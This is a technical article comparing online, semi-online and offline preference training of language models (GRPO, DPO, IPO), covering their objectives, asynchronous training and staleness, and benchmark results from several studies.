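$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

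Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the responses, and $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely a token has become since then. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a good response more likely no longer increases the objective once the token is 20% more likely than under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as Shao and colleagues did, the ratio is 1 at that update and clipping has no effect.

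Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training discourages a good first step in a wrong solution along with the mistake that follows. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better in their experiments but requires a reward model that can score partial solutions.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives each token in a 100-token response four times the weight of one in a 400-token response with the same advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues removed it, partly because they found training with it less stable. Shao and colleagues sampled a group of 64 responses per question, while Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from groups larger than 8.

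### The same group under DPO and GRPO

DPO would use the four answers differently. It picks one correct and one incorrect answer at random, for instance the first and the third:

| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Role in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | Chosen |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | Unused |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | Rejected |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | Unused |

The two updates are more similar than the table suggests. If $g_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, GRPO moves the policy in the direction $g_1 - g_2 - g_3 + g_4$, ignoring its length factor and KL term. DPO moves it in the direction $g_1 - g_3$ for this pair. If the reference equals the current policy, the average of DPO's updates over the four possible pairs has the same direction as GRPO's update. A single random pair then gives a noisier version of the same step. This may help explain why GroupDPO brought no gain, and why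 Lanchantin and colleagues saw little change when they added the GRPO loss to it.

When the reference model stays fixed while the policy trains, DPO gives less weight to a pair that the policy already separates well relative to the reference. GRPO's advantages do not include this adjustment because they depend only on the rewards in the current group.

GRPO and DPO also weight prompts differently. When GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875, and each of the others has −0.125. If four are correct, the advantages are ±0.5, and the positive ones sum to 2 instead of 0.875. This version of GRPO therefore learns most from problems that the policy solves about half the time. DPO takes one pair from each group and gives both pairs the same weight if their margins are equal.

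DPO needs less memory for each update because it trains on only two responses per prompt. But choosing that pair from a larger set still requires generating and scoring every response in the set.

### Generating and training at the same time

In the basic loop, the trainer and the generator take turns, each waiting for the other to finish. Because response lengths vary, the whole system may wait for one long response. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed running both jobs at once. Generation workers keep adding responses to a buffer, while training workers take batches from it and send back new weights every few updates.

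*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes such a system. Training with losses designed for on-policy data was stable when the workers received new weights every one to four updates. The trainers could also mix in stored offline responses.

The age of each response is hard to predict, unlike in semi-online training with a fixed $s$. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a response is being generated from the delay while it waits in the buffer. In AReaL, one of the systems the paper discusses, new weights can arrive in the middle of a response, so different policy versions generate different parts of it.

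The simplest safeguard is an age limit. *DORA* (2026) numbers the policy versions and requires each response to come from a version at most $K$ behind the one in training. With $K = 3$, a trainer at version 12 accepts responses from version 9 onwards. A strict limit is most likely to exclude long responses, because they take the longest to generate. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative, PACE, which discards responses when the buffer becomes too full. It selects them partly by how much their probabilities have changed, so a long response can be kept through several weight updates.

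This speedup makes the data slightly off-policy. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO correct for it with importance weights, the ratios of new to old probabilities, like $\rho$ above. The weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the response has become about 52 times as likely. In a batch with seven other responses whose weights are 1, it would dominate the update, and the effective sample size, by the usual formula, would be only about 1.3.

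Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates in GRPO and a related method. They lowered the learning rate when the effective sample size fell, and kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. Clipping each token's ratio separately, as in the objective above, would not clip the example, because a ratio of 1.02 is well inside the limits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) instead defines GRPO with one ratio for the whole response, which would trigger the clip.

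The DPO loss does not include a probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the responses, so it can use pairs from any source. Among the algorithms that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested, online DPO was the most tolerant of stale data, meaning responses generated by earlier versions of the policy, and larger policies were more tolerant than smaller ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model asynchronously 40% faster than with synchronous training, with the same final performance. Lanchantin and colleagues restricted GRPO to fresh responses because the proof behind PPO's token-by-token correction does not apply when all tokens in a response share one advantage.

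According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), asynchronous systems rest on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough. Some newer methods depend less on this assumption. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports a simple off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding, and needed fewer samples because it could reuse old ones. GRPO's trouble with stale responses may therefore come more from its loss than from the responses.

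Even a synchronous system with $s = 1$ may not be perfectly on-policy. Generation and training often run on different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Zhang and colleagues report that this mismatch stopped the reward from rising during training of the language model MiniMax-M1. Its developers traced most of the error to the output layer, and training progressed again once they computed that layer at higher numerical precision.

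## How much does online training gain on text tasks?

Online training usually beats offline training on text. In the studies below, its advantage ranges from 30 percentage points on a chat benchmark to less than one point averaged over more than 30 tests, depending on the task, the judge and the source of the offline pairs.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

In early 2024, models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods.

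For assistant dialogues, a reward model not used in training scored responses from trained versions of Llama 2 7B. Offline DPO, using pairs from a public dataset, scored 0.611, and PPO scored 0.718. Iterative DPO used the same loss as offline DPO but trained on the model's own new responses, with a learned reward model replacing the dataset's labels. It scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap, though the change of labels may explain part of the gain. On a safety dataset, PPO and four rounds of iterative DPO both produced over 99% safe responses, but those from iterative DPO were much less helpful.

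The differences in programming were larger and are harder to interpret. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, CodeLlama 34B solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO, when it wrote meaningless fragments of code. A score of zero suggests that the training run failed, so it is weak evidence about the value of fresh data.

PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With a small batch and no further adjustments, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised it to 44.4% by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one. The 7B model did no better after PPO than after SFT. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) considers how the quality of the reward model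 and the choice of training prompts affect PPO's results.

These comparisons changed both the loss and the data, so they cannot show which was responsible for the gain. Guo and colleagues found that DPO also improved when it was trained online, which suggests that the data was responsible.

### Changing the refresh rate

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this more directly. Like Tang and colleagues, they kept the loss fixed and changed the data, here by varying the refresh interval $s$. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

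Their mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection. They removed proofs, which a verifier cannot check by matching answers; multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing; and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. This left 261,440 problems, including those held out for testing. For chat, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored responses with the reward model Athene-RM-8B.

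They tested the mathematics models on held-out NuminaMath problems and on Math500, a standard benchmark. They tested the chat models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both rely on a judge. The AlpacaEval win rate includes a correction for judges' tendency to favour longer responses. The mathematics columns below give accuracy in per cent, and the chat columns give scores with GPT-4o as the judge:

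| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

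Offline DPO improved on the starting model on every benchmark, but by less than online DPO. On Math500, it gained 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. On AlpacaEval, it gained only 7.4 points, compared with 30.8. With an older judge, GPT-4-1106, offline DPO achieved nearly half of the online gain on AlpacaEval, but the gap in points between the two methods was larger, with online DPO scoring 83.1 and offline DPO 53.2.

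Refreshing the data even occasionally gave most of online training's advantage over offline training. On mathematics, generating data with a copy of the policy updated every 100 steps matched fully online DPO. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 steps helped nearly as much as refreshing at every step. The main exception is the Arena-Hard score of 43.0 at $s = 10$, but with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the same model scored within a point of online DPO.

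The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. Their mathematics scores differed by less than a point. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 to 50.4), but online DPO scored higher with GPT-4-1106 (60.1 to 55.0). Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval with both judges. GRPO was more sensitive to its group size, and its Math500 score fell to 55.7 with groups of four instead of eight.

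The NuminaMath results are the most precise, with standard errors of about half a point, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500. A third mathematics test, AMC23, had standard errors of 4 to 7 points, too large to tell the methods apart. These errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem and do not include variation between training runs.

### What the experiment isolates

The offline pairs came from the starting model, so the experiment measures only the effect of stale data. Pairs written by a weaker or stronger model might have produced a different gap.

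The mathematics runs also differed in their reference models. Only the semi-online and online DPO runs had a moving reference, which limits drift less tightly and could explain some of their gain. GRPO did about as well with a frozen reference, which counts against this explanation, although its KL penalty was very weak.

The chat comparison avoids this problem, since the reference stayed frozen in every run. However, 1,500 steps with batches of 32 amount to 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts, and an online model generates new responses on each pass. If the offline run reused a single set of responses, the gap partly reflects how varied the responses were, as well as how recent they were.

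### Stability, length and entropy

Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the collapse in response length on mathematics to the starting model, whose short answers were more often correct than its long ones. An unstable run exaggerated this pattern until the answers were too short to be useful, and faster training made this collapse more likely. In stable runs, responses gradually became longer.

In chat tasks, the usual problem was that responses became too long. The reward model gives long responses higher scores, so the policy learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues did not penalise length during training, but they adjusted the rewards for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

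Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, even where response length held steady. A model with low entropy tends to give similar answers each time, which leaves fewer prompts with both a correct and an incorrect answer to pair. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective did not reliably prevent the fall. The offline run showed no fall, but its measurements used responses from the starting model and so could not have detected one. Entropy fell less on chat, where the reward model gives graded scores instead of marking answers right or wrong.

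Some DPO runs diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus epsilon, which keeps the steps similar in size even when the gradients are tiny. If a gradient is consistently around $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves the step at 99% of its normal size, while an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ cuts it to 1%. The larger value prevents large steps on gradients that may be noise. It also slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

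They used $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for chat, where they found $s = 100$ too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts, training made more than three passes over the data in the 100 steps between refreshes. The instability may come from the small prompt set or the optimiser settings, so a refresh interval that fails in one setup may work in another.

Adding a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response did not help. Other researchers had used this term to counter likelihood displacement, but the chosen responses' probabilities did not fall much in these runs, so there was little to correct.

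### Limited transfer between tasks

The gains were mostly limited to the task used for training. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate only from 32.0 to 36.2. Training on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0.

Combining the tasks worked better, but the order mattered:

| Online DPO on | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
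| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that mathematics training helped with chat because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming questions. In the last row, chat training reversed all the gains in mathematics but produced the highest AlpacaEval score of the five.

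The same experiment is a reason for caution about automated judges. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on chat beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without this training on AlpacaEval, by 62.8 to 43.5, but lost to it on Math500, by 35.0 to 67.2. A large gain in win rate can therefore reflect a style of answering that judges score highly, without any broader improvement in ability.

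### Results from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO and 54.4% for SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, the same version of GRPO scored slightly below DPO. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems by itself to produce useful training data.

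On MATH, a harder benchmark, the gap between GRPO and DPO almost disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters (26.6% against 26.5%). Li attributes this to answer format, which matters more on GSM8K. But strict and lenient marking of the GSM8K answers differed by less than 1.4 points at this size, so misplaced or badly formatted answers cannot explain most of the 8.9-point gap on GSM8K. The models were trained only on GSM8K, so another possible explanation is that GRPO's advantage transferred poorly to MATH. Lanchantin and colleagues found a gain on Math500 after training on a much broader set of problems.

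In Li's experiments, two other versions of GRPO, also trained online, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, both well below offline DPO. The study has no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the offline methods changed completely between those sizes, so the 1.5-billion result may not hold for larger models. GRPO and DPO also differ in their loss as well as their data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of online training.

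*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, compares offline and online DPO at a larger scale. The offline pairs came from 24 other models. The online runs used the same prompts but a different judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results depended on the benchmark:

| Training | Development average | Held-out average | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
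|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 20.4 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 38.6 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 85.0 | 49.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by only 0.6 points on average across the benchmarks used during development and by 1.2 on the held-out ones. Its advantage was clearer on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows checkable instructions, such as a required format. From a later checkpoint, online DPO raised the IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline DPO left it nearly unchanged at 80.0. The gain matched that of a separate stage of reinforcement learning with verifiers, although the judge in online DPO scored only general helpfulness.

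On AlpacaEval, offline DPO won by more than 11 points, the reverse of what Lanchantin and colleagues found. The two offline datasets were very different, since many of the chosen responses for Apertus came from models far larger than 8 billion parameters. Running the offline stage before the online one kept most of the AlpacaEval gain and gave higher averages than either method alone. At 70 billion parameters, offline DPO was slightly ahead overall, but the online run used a learning rate and penalty that had worked badly at that size in an earlier test.

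An error in some of the 8-billion-parameter runs helps to explain the IFEval result. The developers meant these runs to be online, but the software kept sampling from the initial policy instead of the updated one. The best of these runs still raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 77.8, while pairs from the 24 other models raised it only to 72.6. Fresh samples cannot have caused the larger gain. Much of it may have come from training on the model's own responses, though the judge and other settings also differed.

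A better offline loss may also reduce the gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) introduces DP3O, a loss that models preferences explicitly while keeping the data fixed. DP3O improves on standard DPO, but according to the paper, iterative methods may still perform better on some tasks.

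## Why does it matter which model wrote the responses?

Online training usually works better than offline training, even when its labels come from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons and so add no information about what people want.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Turning comparisons into a reward model can therefore only lose information. They also prove that online and offline training should arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and both are trained perfectly. If the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy.

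The puzzle concerns reward models trained on the same data. It doesn't arise for a judge or a verifier, which can bring in knowledge that the original comparisons lacked.

### An experiment with the same labels on both sides

Tang and colleagues designed their comparison to study this puzzle. They used T5X language models and four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and conversations from Chat Arena, where users compare chatbots.

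The golden preference model, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on the original human labels, relabelled every pair. The offline runs trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size as the policy, which then labelled new responses from the policy. Both kinds of run started from the same SFT model and used the IPO loss.

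The baseline for the win rate was a policy trained online against the golden model. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The difference in peak win rate was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

Tuning the offline runs further would probably not have removed the gap. Tang and colleagues had tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths offline, and pooled the results. The online runs used one configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

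They then tested five possible explanations: the variety of the responses, their quality, the policy's accuracy as a classifier, the form of the loss and the size of the model.

### The same pairs in a different order

An online run produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, because the policy changes as it generates them. To test whether this variety explains the performance gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline.

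If the pairs stay in their original order, training on them repeats the online run, since the same starting model receives the same batches. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the two runs performed similarly. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy saw the same responses and labels at different times, and it did little better than a policy trained on the original offline dataset. Variety alone therefore could not explain the gap, except possibly on Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online performance.

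Shuffling matters because a pair is most useful when it compares responses the policy might currently write. Shuffling moves some pairs from late in the online run to the start of training, even though the SFT model would rarely produce the responses in them. It also moves some early pairs to near the end, when they may correct mistakes the policy no longer makes.

Performance fell only when shuffling changed the order substantially. This is consistent with the finding that semi-online training works about as well as updating the generator at every step.

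### Better responses did not make better training data

Another possibility is that offline datasets contain too many mediocre responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses in every pair, and having the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, even after 20,000 steps, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that had written the data.

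In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated the response pairs. But the theory assumes that this policy gives every possible response some probability, whereas in practice its samples cover only a small fraction of them.

The form of the loss suggests why the policy can learn so little from such good data. Each pair shows which of two excellent responses is better, and the loss depends only on their relative probabilities. No pair compares an excellent response with the kind the SFT model usually writes, so the loss doesn't directly push the policy away from its usual responses.

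Two further datasets fit this account. In the first, each pair had one response from the SFT model and one from an online policy saved after 800 steps. In the second, the responses came from online policies saved after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets paired responses from policies of clearly different strength, but only the first, which included SFT responses, worked well. It did about as well as the original data, better on some tasks and worse on others.

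The original responses were also close to what the SFT model would write, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both responses from every pair. Many public datasets lack this advantage, so offline training on them may work less well than it did here.

### Good classifiers were not good writers

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier, by predicting that people will prefer the response with the higher implicit reward. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. Online training might therefore work better because its labels come from a more accurate classifier.

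However, improving a policy's classification accuracy did not improve its responses. Online policies classified slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Accuracy also had little relation to win rate among the offline policies.

Offline training repeatedly rewards the policy for ranking the two responses in each of the same pairs. In online training, each update changes which responses the policy writes, so the next batch contains different responses to compare. The policy can therefore keep improving its responses without ever learning to rank a fixed set of pairs.

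None of the policies could classify its own new responses significantly better than chance. In theory, the best policy would classify them accurately, so even the online policies were probably far from optimal.

### A simpler loss and larger models

DPO and IPO are contrastive losses, which compare the chosen response with the rejected one. Tang and colleagues also tried ignoring the rejected response and applying SFT to the chosen one. Online training still did better, except on Chat Arena, where offline training was at least as good.

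With this simpler loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as training online. Coverage may therefore explain much of the gap for SFT-style losses, while contrastive losses also depend on when the policy sees each pair. A plausible reason is that a good response remains a useful example throughout training, but a comparison becomes less useful once the policy no longer produces responses like either one.

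Larger policies did not remove the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and kept the proxy the same. On two of the three tasks they tested, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online pairs and came closer to online performance. The gap between online training and training on the original pairs also narrowed, but more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for large models than the main experiments suggest.

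These results come from one family of models, all small by current standards, and the golden model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that pairs are easier to learn from when they resemble the policy's own responses. They do not fully explain how a reward model trained on the same comparisons can produce a better policy.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

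Swamy and colleagues propose that it matters because judging a response can be easier to learn than writing one. Checking a completed sudoku requires only a short rule, while solving one requires a method for finding the numbers. Someone shown many pairs of correct and incorrect grids might learn the rule long before learning to solve the puzzle.

If preferences work in a similar way, a reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well under that rule, which narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward, so it may need more data to find a good one.

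The reward model does not need to be a smaller network for this to work. Swamy and colleagues point out that large neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. They also prove that, if an offline method could limit its search to the same policies, it would find the same solution as the two-stage method. They know of no practical way to do this other than training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

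Their experiments used Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person, on 600 test posts, and the results are averages over three training runs. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
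| DPO on the SFT model's responses | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the human comparisons, then on the resulting policy's responses | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the last two rows, the policy wrote 25 responses per prompt. A reward model trained on the human comparisons ranked these responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The loss and its settings were the same throughout.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* calls these last two methods online DPO, but they sample all the responses once, before the policy starts training on them. The gain of about 6 points from using the SFT model's responses must therefore come from the responses, their labels or how they were paired, and not from refreshing the data during training.

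Another experiment in the paper suggests that the source of the responses accounts for much of this gain. The SFT model wrote all the pairs, and GPT-4o labelled them in place of people. DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%. The two-stage method, which trains a reward model on the pairs and uses it to label the SFT model's responses, reached 58.8%, so its advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Repeating the process with responses from the DPO-trained policy raised the win rate to 65.2%, which suggests that collecting new responses as the policy improves also helps. GPT-4o was both the labeller and the final judge, so these win rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

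### Tests of the explanation

Several results support the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In picking the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did nearly as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Using a larger reward model to choose among a small policy's summaries did not noticeably help.

Reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit rewards did. At 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model gave those choices an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO. Removing the reference policy from DPO raised its average to 0.567, so the reference explained part of the gap. The rest of the gap was between DPO without a reference, which scores a response by summing its token log-probabilities, and the reward model, which gives the whole response a single score.

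Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make the search easier, even if they contain no new information. They nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online DPO, but the win rate rose by only about half a point at both model sizes.

Their most direct test was to look for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. If the explanation is right, the advantage of the two-stage method should disappear there. They tried two:

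- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, finding a good summary should be almost as simple as recognising one. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of training on the policy's own responses raised it only to 23.2%.
- **Matching a hidden summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference that the model cannot see. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and could then simply copy it. The score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after the further round.

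Both results fit the prediction, but both could have other explanations. When summaries are only two words long, the policy can't drift far from the responses in the dataset, so new responses may have less to correct. In the ROUGE-L task, a learned reward model has no access to the reference either, and its labels may have been too poor to help.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges Swamy and colleagues' explanation more directly. It agrees that a language model's implicit rewards often generalise worse than a separate reward model, especially when the wording changes, but presents evidence against the claim that this happens because generation is harder than verification. If it is right, the held-out comparisons above support the explanation less than they seem to, although the explanation could still be correct about the search for a policy.

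The shuffled-data experiment from Tang and colleagues is also hard to explain this way. The proxy preference model labelled those pairs, so the labels already reflected any simple rule it had learned. Offline training on them still fell short of online training on most tasks. A simpler reward may make good policies easier to identify, but training still has to reach them, and the order of the pairs affects whether it does.

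A clear counterexample would be a task where judging a response is as hard as writing one, but online training keeps its full advantage even with an accurate reward model. Swamy and colleagues also expect the advantage to grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and robotics. They did not test this, and their explanation would be weakened if the advantage did not grow.

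### Pairs from another model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested more directly whether the source of the responses matters. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages. The model wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. For comparison, they repeated the process with responses written by a smaller model, aya-3B. They fixed both datasets before training.

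They trained on each language separately and on all seven together, which gave 14 results on a set of language-understanding tests. EuroLLM's own pairs improved 10 of the 14 results, by up to 3.6 points. Pairs from aya-3B raised scores by at most 1.7 points, and often barely changed them or lowered them slightly.

The contrast is less clear in the detailed results. The pairs from aya-3B produced small gains in 8 of the 14 cases, and their best result, on Danish, exceeded the gain of about 1 point from EuroLLM's own pairs. Across all 14 cases, the average gain was about 0.55 points with EuroLLM's pairs and 0.15 with aya-3B's. Nearly half of the total gain from EuroLLM's pairs came from one Italian result.

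Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the difference comes from which model wrote the responses, not from the responses' quality. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because aya-3B's responses also received lower rewards on average. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would have helped separate them, but they did not do this. When they trained aya-3B on its own responses, it improved in only 7 of the 14 cases, by no more than 0.6 points, so using a model's own responses does not guarantee a large gain.

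They also tried online DPO with EuroLLM on the Danish tests. The model's score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while offline DPO on the model's own responses gained about 0.6. They suggest that online training exploited the reward model's biases, but regard the result as tentative because they tested one language and used only 16 responses per prompt.

### Do gradients vanish on unfamiliar responses?

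Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason in *P2-DPO* to avoid responses from other sources. They train models to answer questions about images with fewer hallucinations, which are claims that the image does not support.

Their argument is about the weight in the DPO gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows. They argue that if the reference policy gives the chosen response almost no probability, the denominator of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero and the response's implicit reward becomes very large. The weight then falls to zero, and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

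This cannot happen at the start of training, because the policy and the reference are then the same model. The numerator and denominator are equal, so the weight is 0.5 however unlikely the response is.

A weaker version of the argument does hold later in training, because the updates can become much smaller long before the policy has learned to produce the chosen response. Take a chosen response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −500 under the reference policy, so a typical token has a probability of about 0.7%. Suppose training raises the log-probability to −480 while that of the rejected response stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now 2 and the weight on the update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. But a typical token in the chosen response still has a probability of only about 0.8%, so the policy will almost never write that response.

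The KL penalty in the underlying objective is also larger when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose training raises the probability of a certain type of answer to 50%. If the reference policy produced such answers 10% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.5. If it produced them one time in a million, the divergence is about 6.2. Online training would not easily find these rare answers either, because the policy would hardly ever sample one. Using responses from another source may be the only practical way to train the policy on such answers, even if DPO learns from them inefficiently.

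*P2-DPO* scores how well preference pairs match the base model, with a large negative value indicating a poor match. Human-corrected pairs averaged −58.5, while the method's two kinds of self-generated pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6. This shows that the human-corrected pairs were less familiar to the model, but the scores don't measure the size of the gradients, so they don't test whether gradients vanish. The method discards pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by too much or too little, which may have improved the scores of its own data.

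The full method beat ordinary DPO with human-corrected pairs on most of the hallucination tests, but it also changed the loss. Without one of the added loss terms, it scored 86.2 on POPE, a test of whether models recognise which objects are in an image, slightly below ordinary DPO's 86.4. This version still beat ordinary DPO on other tests, so the self-generated pairs may have helped.

Using a model's own responses can cause the opposite problem. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) notes that two responses from the same policy are often similar in style and meaning, so comparing them gives a weak training signal. The DPO update depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, which largely cancel when the responses are alike. Sampling many responses and pairing ones with very different scores makes this cancellation less likely. Tang and colleagues' results suggest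 that this approach has limits, since a large difference in quality did not help when both responses were far from what the starting model would write.

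## How many comparisons does each approach need in theory?

An offline method can need far more comparisons than an online one if the model that supplied its data rarely gives good responses. Theorists explain this in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data distribution represents the responses a good policy would give.

### A response that appears once in 1,000 samples

Suppose the starting model gives a certain response to a prompt once in 1,000 samples, and people prefer it to the model's usual responses 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would give this response about 96% of the time, or about 960 times as often as the starting model. This ratio is a simple measure of coverage, and a larger ratio means worse coverage.

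Suppose a particular response appears in about one in 500 pairs sampled from the starting model, and judging how good it is takes 100 comparisons. A fixed dataset sampled from that model would need about 50,000 labelled pairs. An online learner could start with 5,000 labelled pairs, about 10 of which would include the response. If training on those pairs raises the response's probability to 10%, then 18% of new pairs will compare it with a different response, and about 560 more labels will provide the 100 comparisons. The online learner would then need about 5,600 labels in total.

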